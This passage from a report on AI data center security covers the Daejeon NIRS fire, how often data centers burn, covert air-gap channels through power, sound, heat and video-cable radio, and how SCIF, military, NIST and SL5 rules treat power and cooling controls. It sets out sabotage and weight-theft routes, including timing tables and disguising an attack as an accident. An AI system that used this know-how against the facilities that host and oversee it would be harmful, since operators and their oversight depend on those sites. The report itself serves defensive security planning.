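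The fire panel deserves the most attention because it can release the suppression gas on its own. Water is harder to misuse. Many server halls have sprinkler pipes that stay dry until the panel detects a fire, and even then no water falls until heat opens a sprinkler head. An attacker who controlled the panel could fill the pipes but not release the water, though they could also keep the pipes dry during a real fire. The BMS often displays the panel's alarms, but it only needs to receive them. A relay contact can pass on an alarm without letting anyone on the building network send commands to the panel.

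Hardwired devices protect against hackers but not against people on site. Anyone who can reach an emergency power-off button can shut down a data hall, by mistake or on purpose.

### What the Daejeon fire destroyed

A fire on September 26, 2025, at a data center in Daejeon, South Korea, showed how much can be lost when protection fails. It was an accident, so it is not evidence of whether an attacker could start a fire remotely. The data center belonged to the National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for government agencies. That evening, contractors were moving aging lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room. Talib writes that the fire began in the basement, but The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* and other Korean reports place it in the server room.

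In September 2026, South Korea's state auditors published their findings on the fire at the NIRS data center in Daejeon. *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (김, 2026) reports that unregistered subcontractors switched off only one of eight battery racks and did not properly insulate the cables before taking the racks apart. Batteries News' *NIRS data center battery spark triggers chain explosions in Daejeon government compound* reports that black smoke hid the whole room three minutes after the first spark. The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed all 384 battery packs.

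Gas suppression is poorly suited to a battery fire like this one. An overheating cell can set off its neighbors in a chain reaction called thermal runaway. Talib explains that cells of the type used in Daejeon can keep burning without oxygen from the air, so the fire needs cooling, usually with water. But the center's staff feared damage to the computers and asked firefighters to hold back. The staff had not cut the power or put up waterproof covers, though their manual required both. The auditors found that firefighters began spraying water only at 11:13 p.m., about three hours after the fire started.

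The fire took 709 government systems offline, although the burned room held only 96 of them (The Asia Business Daily). The other 613 were elsewhere in the building, and many of them stayed down for weeks. Half of the 709 were back after 21 days. By day 50 the government had restored all 696 that were staying in Daejeon (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*). It moved the remaining 13 to a center in Daegu and restored the last of them shortly before declaring the recovery complete on day 95 (The Asia Business Daily, *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*).

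Those times may not apply to an AI campus. The Korean staff had to restore hundreds of different systems, some of them poorly backed up. A training cluster's software should be easier to restore because the cluster consists mostly of identical servers running one job. The hardware could take longer to replace, since a burned hall would need thousands of scarce GPUs as well as new cabling and cooling.

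Talib puts the permanent loss from G-Drive, the officials' shared file storage, at about 858 terabytes. The center had not backed up G-Drive because its files were large and unstructured, as training data and checkpoints also are. The auditors found that 237 systems had their originals and backups in the same room. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and only seven of those recovery systems proved useful. The auditors put the total cost at 351 billion won, roughly $250 million, of which less than a third was direct damage to buildings and equipment.

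Security rules made matters worse. In May 2024 the center refused a fire safety inspection of its server rooms, saying they were a secure area. The operator of an isolated AI campus would be tempted to do the same, and would also have a reason to keep few copies of its model, since each extra copy could be stolen. An operator can manage both problems by giving fire inspectors security clearance in advance and storing encrypted checkpoints in another building.

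Fixing the weaknesses is taking much longer than restoring the systems did. A year after the fire, the center had moved the batteries out of its server rooms, but disaster recovery for 97 major systems would not be complete until 2028, according to *‘행정망 마비’ 되풀이 막을까…윤호중, 화재 1년 국정자원 점검* (이데일리, 2026). *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (최, 2026) reports that the government has since decided to close the Daejeon center and wants its most important systems to recover from any disaster within an hour.

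### How often data centers burn

Accidental fires and power failures at data centers appear to be getting more common, though the size of the increase depends heavily on the source. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* drew on the Energy Incident Register, a public list compiled from published reports. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026) gives the figures as eight incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 by mid-October. Of the 93 incidents since 2010, 52 were fires or other heat-related events. UPS equipment and battery rooms accounted for 22 of the 93, and backup generators for 15.

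The register then grew to 174 incidents, and nearly all the additions were old ones. The original list implied about three incidents a year before 2024 and 17 a year since, a fivefold rise. The longer list implies about nine a year before 2024 and 18 since, so the rate only doubled. Even that may exaggerate the increase in risk at any one site, because there are many more data centers than in 2010 and recent incidents are easier to find online.

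In late 2022, Uptime Institute (2022) considered data center fires infrequent and saw no increase relative to the number of facilities. Its *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks* (2026) finds that major fires have gradually become more frequent, partly because more sites use lithium-ion batteries. It cites a June 2026 fire in a New Delhi battery room that caused extensive damage.

Roughly 20 incidents happen each year, so a deliberate fire or power failure could easily pass for an accident. Published reports on 53 of the register's first 93 incidents did not identify the equipment at fault, and a bad fire can destroy the controllers that would have recorded the cause. Operators would have a better chance of distinguishing sabotage from an accident if they kept copies of the battery and fire-panel logs outside the rooms those systems protect.

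## Signaling into an isolated site through power lines, sound and heat

An attacker who has planted an implant at an isolated campus may want to choose the day it acts. A hidden cellular radio could receive a command to activate it in an outdoor battery container, but not inside a shielded room. Electricity, sound and heat cross an air gap, and researchers have used all three as covert channels, which pass data through a medium not meant for communication.

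Most of this research is about getting stolen data out. Malware inside the site sends the data, and the thief can receive it with any instrument that fits near the wiring or the building. A saboteur sending a command in can use a powerful transmitter, but the receiver has to be something already inside, with a suitable sensor and hidden code that reads it. Experiments that get data out are therefore weak evidence about whether a saboteur could send commands in.

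### Data sent out over power lines

*PowerHammer* (Guri et al., 2018) showed that malware can send data through a computer's power cable by making the processor switch rapidly between busy and idle. The current in the cable rises and falls in a pattern that encodes the data, and a sensor clamped around the cable detects the pattern. In laboratory tests at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, a desktop PC sent 1,000 bits per second without errors. A server sent 100 bits per second without errors, but at 500 about a quarter of the bits were wrong.

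The rate fell sharply when the researchers moved the sensor to the main electrical panel, where many other devices added noise. The usually quoted rate there is 10 bits per second, but 4.2% of those bits were wrong. The PC sent 3 bits per second without errors, though each test was only 200 bits long. The researchers did not test the server at the panel, and its signal was weaker than the PC's.

Other work on the computer also interfered with the signal. Playing a video or editing a document weakened it by a quarter or more, and heavy calculation greatly increased the errors. AI servers calculate heavily nearly all the time, so malware on them would probably have to interrupt the training job to send anything.

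The method requires malware on the sending computer and a probe attached to the site's wiring. The probe must then send the data on, perhaps by Wi-Fi, and a guarded campus might detect that signal. An intruder who could reach the electrical panel could instead switch off the power.

In *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis*, Wolf, Larson and Thornton (2026) measured electrical noise without a clamp, from an ordinary outlet near an isolated rack of servers and on the same circuit breaker. Switching one virtual machine in the rack between idle and full load changed the noise clearly enough to carry at least 1 bit per second. They tested resistance to interference by adding artificial noise, which is probably an easier test than a hall full of other racks. They also assumed a malicious insider, who could often take out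 far more data on a portable storage device.

Power lines reveal some information even without malware. When a server draws more current through a shared cable, the voltage drops slightly for every machine on that cable, according to

V = V₀ − IR

where V₀ is the supply voltage, I the current and R the cable's resistance. Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, used this effect in a data center prototype to estimate how much power other companies' servers were using. The correlation with the true pattern was above 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. That reveals how hard the servers are working, but not what they are computing.

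### Sound in a noisy hall

*POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) describes malware that turns a computer's power supply into a crude loudspeaker by varying the processor's load. The malware sent 50 bits per second, and reception worked up to 2.5 meters away. The receiver has to be close enough to pick up the sound over surrounding noise (The Register, 2020), which is a severe limit in a data hall full of fans and pumps.

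Sound could carry commands into an isolated site only if a machine there had a microphone or something that works like one. In an earlier experiment cited by Guri and colleagues, two laptops exchanged 20 bits per second over 19 meters using inaudible sound, but both were infected and had speakers and microphones, which servers rarely have.

In *Why Some Like It Loud*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded server fans in a working data center, where the fans speed up when servers work harder. They had to filter out the noise of the air conditioning, and then detected just over half of the periods of high power use they were looking for. The fans in that test were responding to ordinary work. A deliberate signal might be easier to recognize, but it would have to compete with the same background noise.

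### Commands sent inward as heat

Heat is the slowest of these channels, but it has the clearest demonstrations of sending a command into an isolated computer. *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015) placed two desktop PCs side by side, as in an office where an employee uses one computer for a secret network and another for the internet. Malware on one PC ran its processor hard to warm the other PC, where a second piece of malware read the temperature from built-in sensors. With almost no gap between the PCs, the second one warmed by 1°C in three minutes and by 4°C in 26 minutes.

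The two PCs could exchange 1 to 8 bits per hour in either direction, at distances of up to 40 centimeters. In one demonstration, one PC sent the other a command to fire a toy rocket. The method was much slower in the middle of a room, where warm air drifted away and the first one-degree rise in temperature took about 25 minutes.

*HVACKer* (Mirsky, Guri and Elovici, 2017) used an air conditioner to send data to malware on a PC three meters away in a small office. The air conditioner's target temperature varied between 23°C and 26°C, and the malware tracked the changes through a motherboard sensor. Each bit took a minute and a half, for a rate of 40 bits per hour (the paper's introduction misprints this as 40 per second). A 134-bit message containing a new encryption key took more than three hours. The channel is one-way, so the attacker cannot tell whether any computer has received the message.

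Mirsky and colleagues assume that the PC is already infected and that the attacker controls the air conditioning over the internet. An attacker with that much control at an AI campus could already stop the servers by cutting their cooling. The channel would mainly help someone who wanted to command malware inside the servers, for example to corrupt files without causing an obvious outage. Mirsky and colleagues recommend disconnecting the air conditioning from the internet, which would block the route they tested.

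A server hall is also a bad place to hide such a signal. Mirsky and colleagues note that operators keep its temperature steady day and night, so repeated rises and falls would stand out in the records. An AI rack also produces over 100 kilowatts of heat and sheds most of it into liquid, so a small change in air temperature might barely register on its sensors. The researchers planned to repeat their small-office experiment in a server farm, which would have been a much better test for an AI campus.

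### How a large campus filters electrical signals

*Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent measurement. With permission, the researchers varied the load on several processor nodes of one of the world's top 20 supercomputers once a second. The voltage in their laboratory, about a kilometer away and supplied through the same substation, rose and fell by 0.2 volts in the same rhythm.

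This shows that a change in computing load can be detected well outside the building. But the researchers sent a steady rhythm rather than data, and they knew what to look for. Simply switching the load on and off at that speed could carry only a bit or two per second, even under ideal conditions.

According to Alexakis and colleagues, a data center's power equipment absorbs most variations at thousands of cycles per second but lets through those below about 10. PowerHammer used frequencies between 5,000 and 24,000 cycles per second, so little of its signal should get past a large UPS. Ordinary mains filters would block less of it, because most target higher frequencies. Even a UPS is an imperfect barrier. In a small GPU test, Ji and colleagues found that some of a fast disturbance reappeared at lower frequencies inside the UPS.

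Training interferes with slow signals because its power use also swings about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data center's supply and found that five minutes of readings would identify at least 96% of training runs whose operator did nothing to hide them. An outsider with such a meter could detect a training run without planting malware, but would not obtain the model.

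The size of the campus makes a deliberate message even harder to send. A server that draws 10 kilowatts is one ten-thousandth of a 100-megawatt load. Malware would have to vary the power draw of many servers in step to produce a signal detectable outside the fence, and staff would probably notice the lost training time. The batteries that some campuses use to absorb power swings would also hide slow signals. Kimpson and colleagues note that a large enough energy store would erase the pattern at the meter, although a probe between the store and the servers could still detect it.

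Power conditioning protects servers better against incoming signals than against outgoing ones. The power supply has to follow the servers' changing demand, so slow swings reach the grid unless stored energy covers them. A UPS that converts the current twice removes most of the variation in the incoming voltage because it generates a fresh supply for the servers. Equipment that runs directly from the mains lacks this protection. None of these power-line experiments sent a command into a site, so whether this is feasible remains largely untested.

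### A model's weights and a short message

The time needed to send a message is

t = N / R

where N is its length in bits and R is the data rate. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a model has a trillion of them, stored in one byte each, they take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table compares that with a 128-bit encryption key and ignores errors and any extra bits needed to manage the transmission.

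| Channel | Direction tested | Rate | Time for a key | Time for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A PC's power cable | Out | 1,000 bits per second | 0.13 seconds | 250 years |
| A server's power cable | Out | 100 bits per second | 1.3 seconds | 2,500 years |
| Sound from a power supply | Out | 50 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 5,100 years |
| Main electrical panel | Out | 10 bits per second | 13 seconds | 25,000 years |
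| Outlet near a server rack | Out | 1 bit per second | 2 minutes | 250,000 years |
| Air conditioner to PC | In | 40 bits per hour | 3.2 hours | 23 million years |
| Heat between two PCs | Both | 8 bits per hour | 16 hours | 114 million years |

Using many servers at once would not help enough. A thousand servers sending 100 bits per second each would take two and a half years to transmit the weights, and the thief would need a sensor on every cable. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would still leave more than seven months of uninterrupted transmission.

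Radio can be much faster. The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* describes malware that makes a video cable transmit data by radio at up to 8.1 megabits per second. At that rate, the same weights would take about 11 days to send. The longest range, 208 meters, was measured separately, so the test did not achieve both at once. The technique also needs a video cable in use, and most AI servers run without a screen. Even so, these figures make bulk theft by radio harder to dismiss than theft by heat or sound.

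Short secrets are much easier to steal. *BeatCoin* (2018) estimates that the power-line method could leak a cryptocurrency wallet's private key in seconds or minutes. An AI company may depend on equally short secrets, such as the key to encrypted checkpoints backed up in another building. A thief who has copied those files needs only the key to read them.

Preventing every leak of this size may not be possible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on a device for monitoring an AI cluster's data links, calls it "likely futile" to try to make leaking even single bits impossible. That judgment covers only channels through the device, and the paper treats the physical air gap as a separate challenge. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) addresses it. MIRI, a nonprofit research institute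 concerned with the dangers of AI, wants to be able to verify international agreements by monitoring network cables, which works only if almost all communication passes through them.

### Implants that need no signal

An order to an implant can be much shorter than an encryption key, so even a very slow channel might be enough for sabotage. But blocking every channel would not remove the danger, because an implant that acts on a date or a local condition needs no message. Mirsky and colleagues observe that malware cut off from its attacker by an air gap generally has to act on its own, as Stuxnet did.

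Blocking the channels still makes the attacker's job harder, because the attacker cannot change the implant's timing after delivery. A state that wants to disrupt a campus at the start of a war is unlikely to know when the war will start at the time the equipment ships. A local trigger condition is a poor substitute for an order, because it depends on events at the site rather than the state's decision. If the implant acted too early, it could expose the operation and provoke the war its makers were preparing for.

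Attackers can also hide instructions in something that staff or technicians carry into a site, which works much better than warming the air. The air conditioner in the HVACKer experiment would need more than 2,000 years to send as much data as a 100-megabyte firmware update on a USB stick. An operator worried about sabotage should control what people carry in before spending much on blocking heat or sound. Hardwired trips and manual controls are also a better investment than such blocking, because they limit the damage whether the implant receives an order or acts on its own.

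## How classified facilities treat building control systems

The US government has protected buildings against foreign intelligence services for decades. Security Level 5 (SL5), a proposed level of AI security meant to withstand the most capable states, draws on the government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The intelligence agencies wrote those rules to stop leaks and break-ins. The Defense Department has separate rules for the control systems in its buildings, and these also cover keeping the equipment running. A chiller that cools a secure military building can be subject to both sets of rules.

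### What may cross the wall of a SCIF

US agencies and their contractors handle the most closely held intelligence in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which can be a single room or a whole building. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, requires all SCIFs to meet uniform standards. The details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The stated aims are to keep unauthorized people from seeing or learning the intelligence, to detect break-ins, and to protect against "compromising emanations", which are stray signals that reveal what a machine is processing. They don't include keeping the power on or the rooms cool.

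The requirements for ducts, pipes and wires match those aims.

| What crosses the perimeter | Requirement | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Air ducts | Soundproofing that meets the SCIF's acoustic standard | Stop people outside from overhearing speech |
| Duct openings larger than 96 square inches | Steel bars or a grille, with a hatch for inspecting them | Stop a person from climbing in |
| Metal pipes and conduits | Grounding or a nonconducting section, if a specialist recommends it | Stop stray signals from traveling out along the metal |
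| Power lines | A single point of entry, where practical | Limit the number of openings |
| Spare conduits | Acoustic filling and a cap | Stop people outside from overhearing speech |

An opening of 96 square inches might measure 8 by 12 inches. A slot 5 inches high and 40 inches wide has about twice that area but needs no bars, because the rule exempts openings less than six inches across in one direction. A drawing in the specifications labels the bars "man-bar". They block a person from getting through the duct, whether the air in it is cold or hot.

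The rules on portable electronics also reflect a concern with signals going out rather than coming in. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center rates receive-only pagers and radios as low-risk, so an official may let people bring them in without special precautions. These devices cannot send secrets out, but an implant meant for sabotage may need only a receiver. The rating covers devices that people carry, so it would not excuse a receiver hidden in a chiller.

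The intrusion alarm is the one system that the specifications are strict about keeping running. It needs 24 hours of backup power, and a technician must start repairs within four hours of a fault report. Cooling has no comparable requirement. Emergency plans must cover fire, natural disaster, civil unrest and failure of the alarm. At sites that a hostile crowd or army might overrun, the plans must also allow for a loss of electricity, but only in the instructions for destroying or removing secret material.

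### What the specifications require for building systems

The specifications briefly cover what they call environmental infrastructure systems, such as environmental controls, power control units and UPS units. People seeking approval for a SCIF must state on a standard checklist whether it contains any of these systems. They must also list every outside connection to a system that serves the SCIF, including connections for remote monitoring and control. The checklist covers the measures taken against "malicious activity, intrusion, and exploitation".

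That wording is broad enough to include sabotage, and it applies to a chiller that serves the SCIF from outside. But the passage requires only disclosure and sets no minimum protection, so the accrediting official, who approves the SCIF, has to decide whether the listed measures are good enough. The passage is in a telecommunications chapter whose first aim is to protect information. An official following that aim might reasonably accept a remote link that could switch off the chiller but could not carry any secrets.

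Other rules protect equipment incidentally. Maintenance workers inside a SCIF need a clearance or a knowledgeable, cleared escort. Anyone maintaining telecommunications devices remotely must generally work from another SCIF or an adjacent controlled area, over an encrypted link. These rules would make it harder to tamper with a UPS inside the SCIF, but a technician working on a chiller behind the building might have no escort.

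The rules for SCIFs abroad come closest to requiring a search for implants. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center may require specially trained technicians to watch the builders of these SCIFs and "thwart implanted technical collection devices". The Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes inspecting or pre-approving everything that goes into a SCIF, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers", and then keeping it in secure storage. This practice appears to be mainly for overseas projects. Inspectors searching an air handler for a microphone would have a good chance of also noticing an unexplained radio, but would be much less likely to notice altered firmware.

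### The 2025 changes to SCIF standards

In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence told all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) calls that year's update the largest since 2010 and says SCIFs must now have filters on their power lines and radio shielding built into their walls, ceilings and doors. The 2021 specifications required shielding only where a specialist called for it.

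The changes should make it harder to send a command to an implant inside a SCIF, although they are meant to stop signals from getting out. They would do little to protect a chiller or battery container outside the shielding. Stolley and colleagues mention no new rules for building controls, but they are lawyers writing for landlords and contractors, so the omission is only weak evidence that the update did not change those rules.

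### The Defense Department's separate rules

The Defense Department builds its own SCIFs to the intelligence agencies' standards and adds requirements in its Unified Facilities Criteria (UFC) series. *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (UFC 4-010-05, 2023) has a two-paragraph cybersecurity section. The first paragraph requires designers and builders to follow UFC 4-010-06 for all facility-related control systems, the department's term for the OT in its buildings.

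For each system critical to a building's mission, the designers must agree with the command that will use the building on ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. All three must be at least moderate. In the federal scheme, moderate means that a failure would do serious harm, and high means that the harm would be severe or catastrophic.

Unlike the SCIF specifications, these ratings account for sabotage, because they cover integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Stuxnet's false sensor readings were an attack on integrity, and an outage is a loss of availability. The moderate rating is only a minimum. If losing one chiller plant would stop an entire AI campus, its owner could justify a high rating for availability while leaving confidentiality at moderate, because there is little need to keep water temperatures secret.

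The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-06* (2023) is the main document on building control security. The Standards.ie catalog entry, *Cybersecurity Of Facility-Related Control Systems (FRCS)* (2023), gives its scope as all facility-related control systems "which include a network". Taken literally, that excludes a chiller whose controller is not connected to anything. Remote intruders can't reach such a chiller, but an infected service laptop could still compromise it.

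According to HPAC Engineering's *Design Guidance for Cybersecuring Facility-Related Control Systems*, an earlier edition of UFC 4-010-06 set out five steps for designers. The first step covered the three ratings, which the system's owner and an authorizing official chose based on the organization's mission and the details of the system. The rules also apply beyond military bases. In September 2023 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2023) issued a bulletin on using UFC 4-010-06 for every control system it designs or builds, including those in its civil works.

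The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's UFC 4-010-06 may no longer be in force, since one copy has "CANCELLED" stamped on its pages. A newer edition may have replaced it, because the Air Force still cited the document by number in August 2026.

### How the Air Force applies them

The August 2026 memorandum from the Department of the Air Force has the most practical detail. It requires each base to keep an inventory of its control systems, including their firmware versions, and to identify the ones its missions depend on. If a critical building relies on such a system, engineers must design or renovate the system so that staff can run it by hand. An AI campus would need the same ability to run its cooling by hand if an intruder took over the controls.

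The memorandum sets a goal of reducing the cyber risk to these critical systems to the level of the physical risk. An attacker should gain no more by hacking a pump than by walking up to it. The Department of the Air Force also wants mechanical redundancy, so that no mission depends on a single system.

Its network rules would block several routes that attackers have used elsewhere. Control systems may not connect to the commercial internet unless both the authorizing official and the Defense Department's chief information officer approve. Modems must stay on dedicated circuits within the base or have a relay or similar mechanical barrier against outside access. This rule would have hindered the attackers who reached a Polish heating plant through a modem on a private cellular network. The authorizing official will not approve Bluetooth, and bases must replace radio links with cables where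 practical.

Some control systems are not physically separate, however. They run on a partitioned section of the base's ordinary unclassified network, so they depend on the security of the shared switches. Others use a dedicated control-system network.

Maintenance contracts must forbid vendors from connecting their own laptops to the equipment, so technicians use a government computer instead. Staff download signed or otherwise verifiable software onto a disc, scan it for malware, load it through that computer, and then wipe or destroy the disc. These steps would have blocked the laptop route that Stuxnet used, but they would not reliably stop an update that someone had altered at the manufacturer before it was signed.

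The Department of the Air Force allows remote maintenance only as a last resort. A senior engineer at the base must approve it in writing, and staff must log the session and block access outside the agreed time. In an emergency, the base's chief engineer may let a contractor use its own equipment if no government computer is readily available. An attacker could try to exploit this exception by causing a breakdown and then entering with the repair crew or sending malware in on its equipment.

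The memorandum also assigns each requirement a tier that determines who can waive it. The contract ban on vendor laptops is in the strictest tier. But the rules requiring staff to escort technicians and make them use government computers are in the lowest tier, so the base commander can generally waive them.

### One chiller under three sets of rules

Suppose an Air Force base has a SCIF that fills most of a building, with a chiller outside the back wall. The chiller's manufacturer wants to monitor it over the internet.

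| | SCIF specifications | Defense Department criteria | Air Force memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The accrediting official approves the SCIF and sees the chiller's outside connections on the checklist | The owner and the authorizing official rate it, in consultation with the command using the building | The authorizing official must approve it before it starts operating |
| How it is networked | No fixed rule, but the checklist must list outside connections | UFC 4-010-06 governs the design | On a separate or partitioned network, or on its own, with no internet link unless two officials approve |
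| Who may service it | No clearance or escort rule, as long as it is outside the SCIF | Each military service sets its own policy | A technician with verified credentials, an escort and a government computer |

Under the SCIF specifications alone, the accrediting official might allow the manufacturer's internet link to the chiller. The official would consider whether the link could leak secrets, and a chiller with no connection to the computers inside would pose little risk of that. The Air Force's rules would normally prohibit the link regardless of that risk.

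The abbreviation AO can refer to two different officials. The accrediting official is responsible for the secrets in the room, and the authorizing official is responsible for the risk to the control system. The command that uses the building has to tell the authorizing official how much the computers depend on the chiller, because a cooling engineer may not know what is inside a classified room.

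If the chiller were inside the SCIF, the SCIF specifications would also require its technicians to have a clearance or an escort. An AI company could get some of this benefit by putting its plant rooms inside the same secure perimeter as its servers. This is harder to do with outdoor equipment such as cooling towers.

None of the three sets of rules, as they apply to this chiller, would reliably reveal a part hidden in it at the factory. The Department of the Air Force requires the vendor to supply an inventory of hardware and software and to scan the system for known weaknesses. But the inventory, like an HBOM, covers only the parts the vendor declares.

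### Extra rules for military data centers

The Department of Defense sets further criteria for military data centers in *C5ISR Facilities* (UFC 4-141-03, 2024). C5ISR is the military's abbreviation for command, communications, intelligence and related work. The document covers automated data processing centers, communications buildings and similar sites. It has sections on cybersecurity and automated controls, but its stated purpose is to make these buildings redundant and resilient.

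The Department of Defense sorts buildings into four grades. Grades 2 and 3 use N+1 cooling and Grade 4 uses N+2 or 2N, where N is the number of machines needed to carry the full load. A site that needs four chillers therefore has five under N+1, six under N+2 and eight under 2N. Grade 4 sites can have two complete power systems, each with a spare machine. The department also covers black start, the ability to restart a site without outside power, which an off-grid AI campus would need after losing all its generators.

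These requirements fill a gap in the SCIF specifications, because a site with spare chillers can survive the sabotage of one or two. Spares help less if they share a controller or a firmware flaw with the other chillers. The CyrusOne campus near Chicago is listed as having N+2 chillers, the same level as some Grade 4 designs, but it still overheated after staff set the cooling towers incorrectly. A Grade 4 site would be better protected if its two halves used controllers from different manufacturers, but staff would have to maintain both kinds.

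### Where practice falls short of the rules

The Air Force acknowledges several gaps in its memorandum. No central office manages control systems across the service, and the Department of the Air Force does not intend to create one, so some duties that its cybersecurity policy assigns to program managers "cannot be fulfilled". A specialist unit monitors the dedicated control network for attacks, but officials have yet to decide who will monitor the remaining systems. Further guidance on mission-critical systems is "forthcoming".

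Funding is another weakness because each base has to pay for its own security fixes, which compete with other local needs. Base commanders must receive regular briefings on overdue fixes, which suggests that delays are common enough to need a procedure.

In March 2025, the Air Force also formally accepted the risk of using unencrypted radio links to report fire alarms to a central station. Bases that use these links must monitor the risk and train their staff. An eavesdropper could learn when a building has an alarm, and an attacker might be able to fake or block one if the system has no other way to verify messages.

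These are admissions by an Air Force policy office, not an auditor's findings. They are credible because the Air Force had no reason to invent them, but they do not show how many bases break the rules or how often.

Compliance is also hard to judge for SCIFs. Stolley and colleagues reported that defense contractors had until the end of 2025 to produce plans for meeting the new standards, and then four to five years to carry them out. The government has since dropped the requirement for a plan, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* by the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield. The consultancy says this means "less certainty, not less compliance", since the standards remain. But without the plans, officials have one less way to find out which sites are behind.

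SCIFs and building control systems are also inspected on different schedules. Accrediting officials may review a SCIF only once every five years, although its security officer must inspect it every year and report any change that affects security. The Department of the Air Force requires a security scan every 90 days, even for control systems isolated from other networks. The shorter interval suits building controls better because a technician can change a controller's firmware in one visit without altering anything a SCIF inspector would normally check.

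In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) replaced the policy on national security systems, the computers that agencies use for intelligence, military command and similar work. It lets the director of the NSA issue emergency orders about these systems, including those that a company runs for an agency. The memorandum does not mention building controls, but the Air Force treats a control system as a national security system if it meets the legal definition. An AI company that ran a campus for an intelligence agency might receive such an order about its chillers. These rules would not apply to a campus that served only private customers unless the company adopted them by choice or a contract required it.

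## Whether isolation standards for AI data centers cover power and cooling

A private AI company that chose to adopt outside security rules would probably start with documents written for AI data centers rather than military bases. The two most important are 2026 drafts, one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's cybersecurity guidance, and one from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with the leading AI companies. Neither sets specific requirements for the computers that control power and cooling. NIST has left the subject to another project, and the SL5 draft covers this equipment only if it shares a room or a network with the servers, or if the operator decides to count it as critical.

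### What NIST's draft covers

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's main response so far is SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026) released on July 27. The draft divides an AI data center into four zones, for computing, data storage, outside access and management. None of the zones includes chillers, UPS units or building controllers. The introduction excludes the site perimeter, the building, the operational technology for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff from the document's scope, and leaves them to a "correlative initiative".

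Guo and Tomlinson return to facility OT once, in a passage on denial of service (attacks that make a system unavailable). They note that attacks on power and cooling can have this effect, but refer the reader to "a separate ongoing effort" for remedies. They also warn that states may tamper with hardware before delivery to enable sabotage, but they name only computing equipment, such as servers, AI chips and networking gear.

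None of the draft's recommendations concerns facility equipment, though one would help after an outage. That recommendation is to design training to survive hardware failures, using checkpoints and a technique called dynamic replay. When one server fails, dynamic replay has the others recompute only the work it lost. This suits the loss of a few machines, but if the cooling fails and a whole hall stops, no servers are left to do the replay, and the operator has to go back to a checkpoint.

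In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" to mean only its computing environment, which could cause trouble later. The document is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that federal contractors already have to follow other NIST publications that began as guidance. A government buyer might one day require compliance with SP 800-239, assuming that it covers the whole site, and end up with a contract that requires nothing about the chillers.

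### NIST's other work on building controls

Guo and Tomlinson took public comments until September 25, 2026. Neither a revised draft nor the promised work on operational technology (OT) appears to have come out by early December.

NIST is clearly aware of the subject. Days before releasing the draft, it held a workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, whose topics included operational technology (OT), facility construction and power. In August, *NIST Releases Tips & Tactics for Building Automation & Control System Cybersecurity* (Stouffer, 2026) announced advice on building controls in general. NIST also has a project to develop security guidance for people who own, design and equip buildings.

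The closest companion to SP 800-239 is NIST's general guide to OT security, SP 800-82. In September, NIST released a draft of the guide's fourth revision, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which adds building automation to the sectors it introduces. The announcement does not mention AI data centers or describe the guide as covering what SP 800-239 leaves out.

The third revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* adapts the agency's main catalog of security controls to OT, with separate sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An AI company could apply the high-impact set to its building management system now, without waiting for the new edition, but nothing requires it to.

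A companion guide for AI data centers would still be useful. A general guide also has to cover water plants and freight railways, so it is unlikely to address servers that may have less than a minute of cooling left when the pumps stop, or batteries that have to absorb swings in power demand during a training run.

### Where SL5 puts the air gap

Isolation is a minor theme in the NIST draft, which mentions physical air gaps only as something data centers sometimes need. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes an air gap mandatory. Version 0.1, published in March, assumes an adversary that can devote the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion to one operation.

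In the draft, the servers that develop, train and run the protected models form the SL5 Network, which must not connect to any outside network. The models stay in more tightly isolated sections called Weight Enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeated every other protection still could not get a large model out in a useful time. The limit does not hinder a saboteur, who does not need to take data out.

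All this equipment must be in Red Zones, which are rooms or buildings built to some of the SCIF standards. Any area with no network path to protected information is a Black Zone, so a plant room full of chillers can be one even if the chillers' controllers are connected to the internet and losing the chillers would stop every server on the site.

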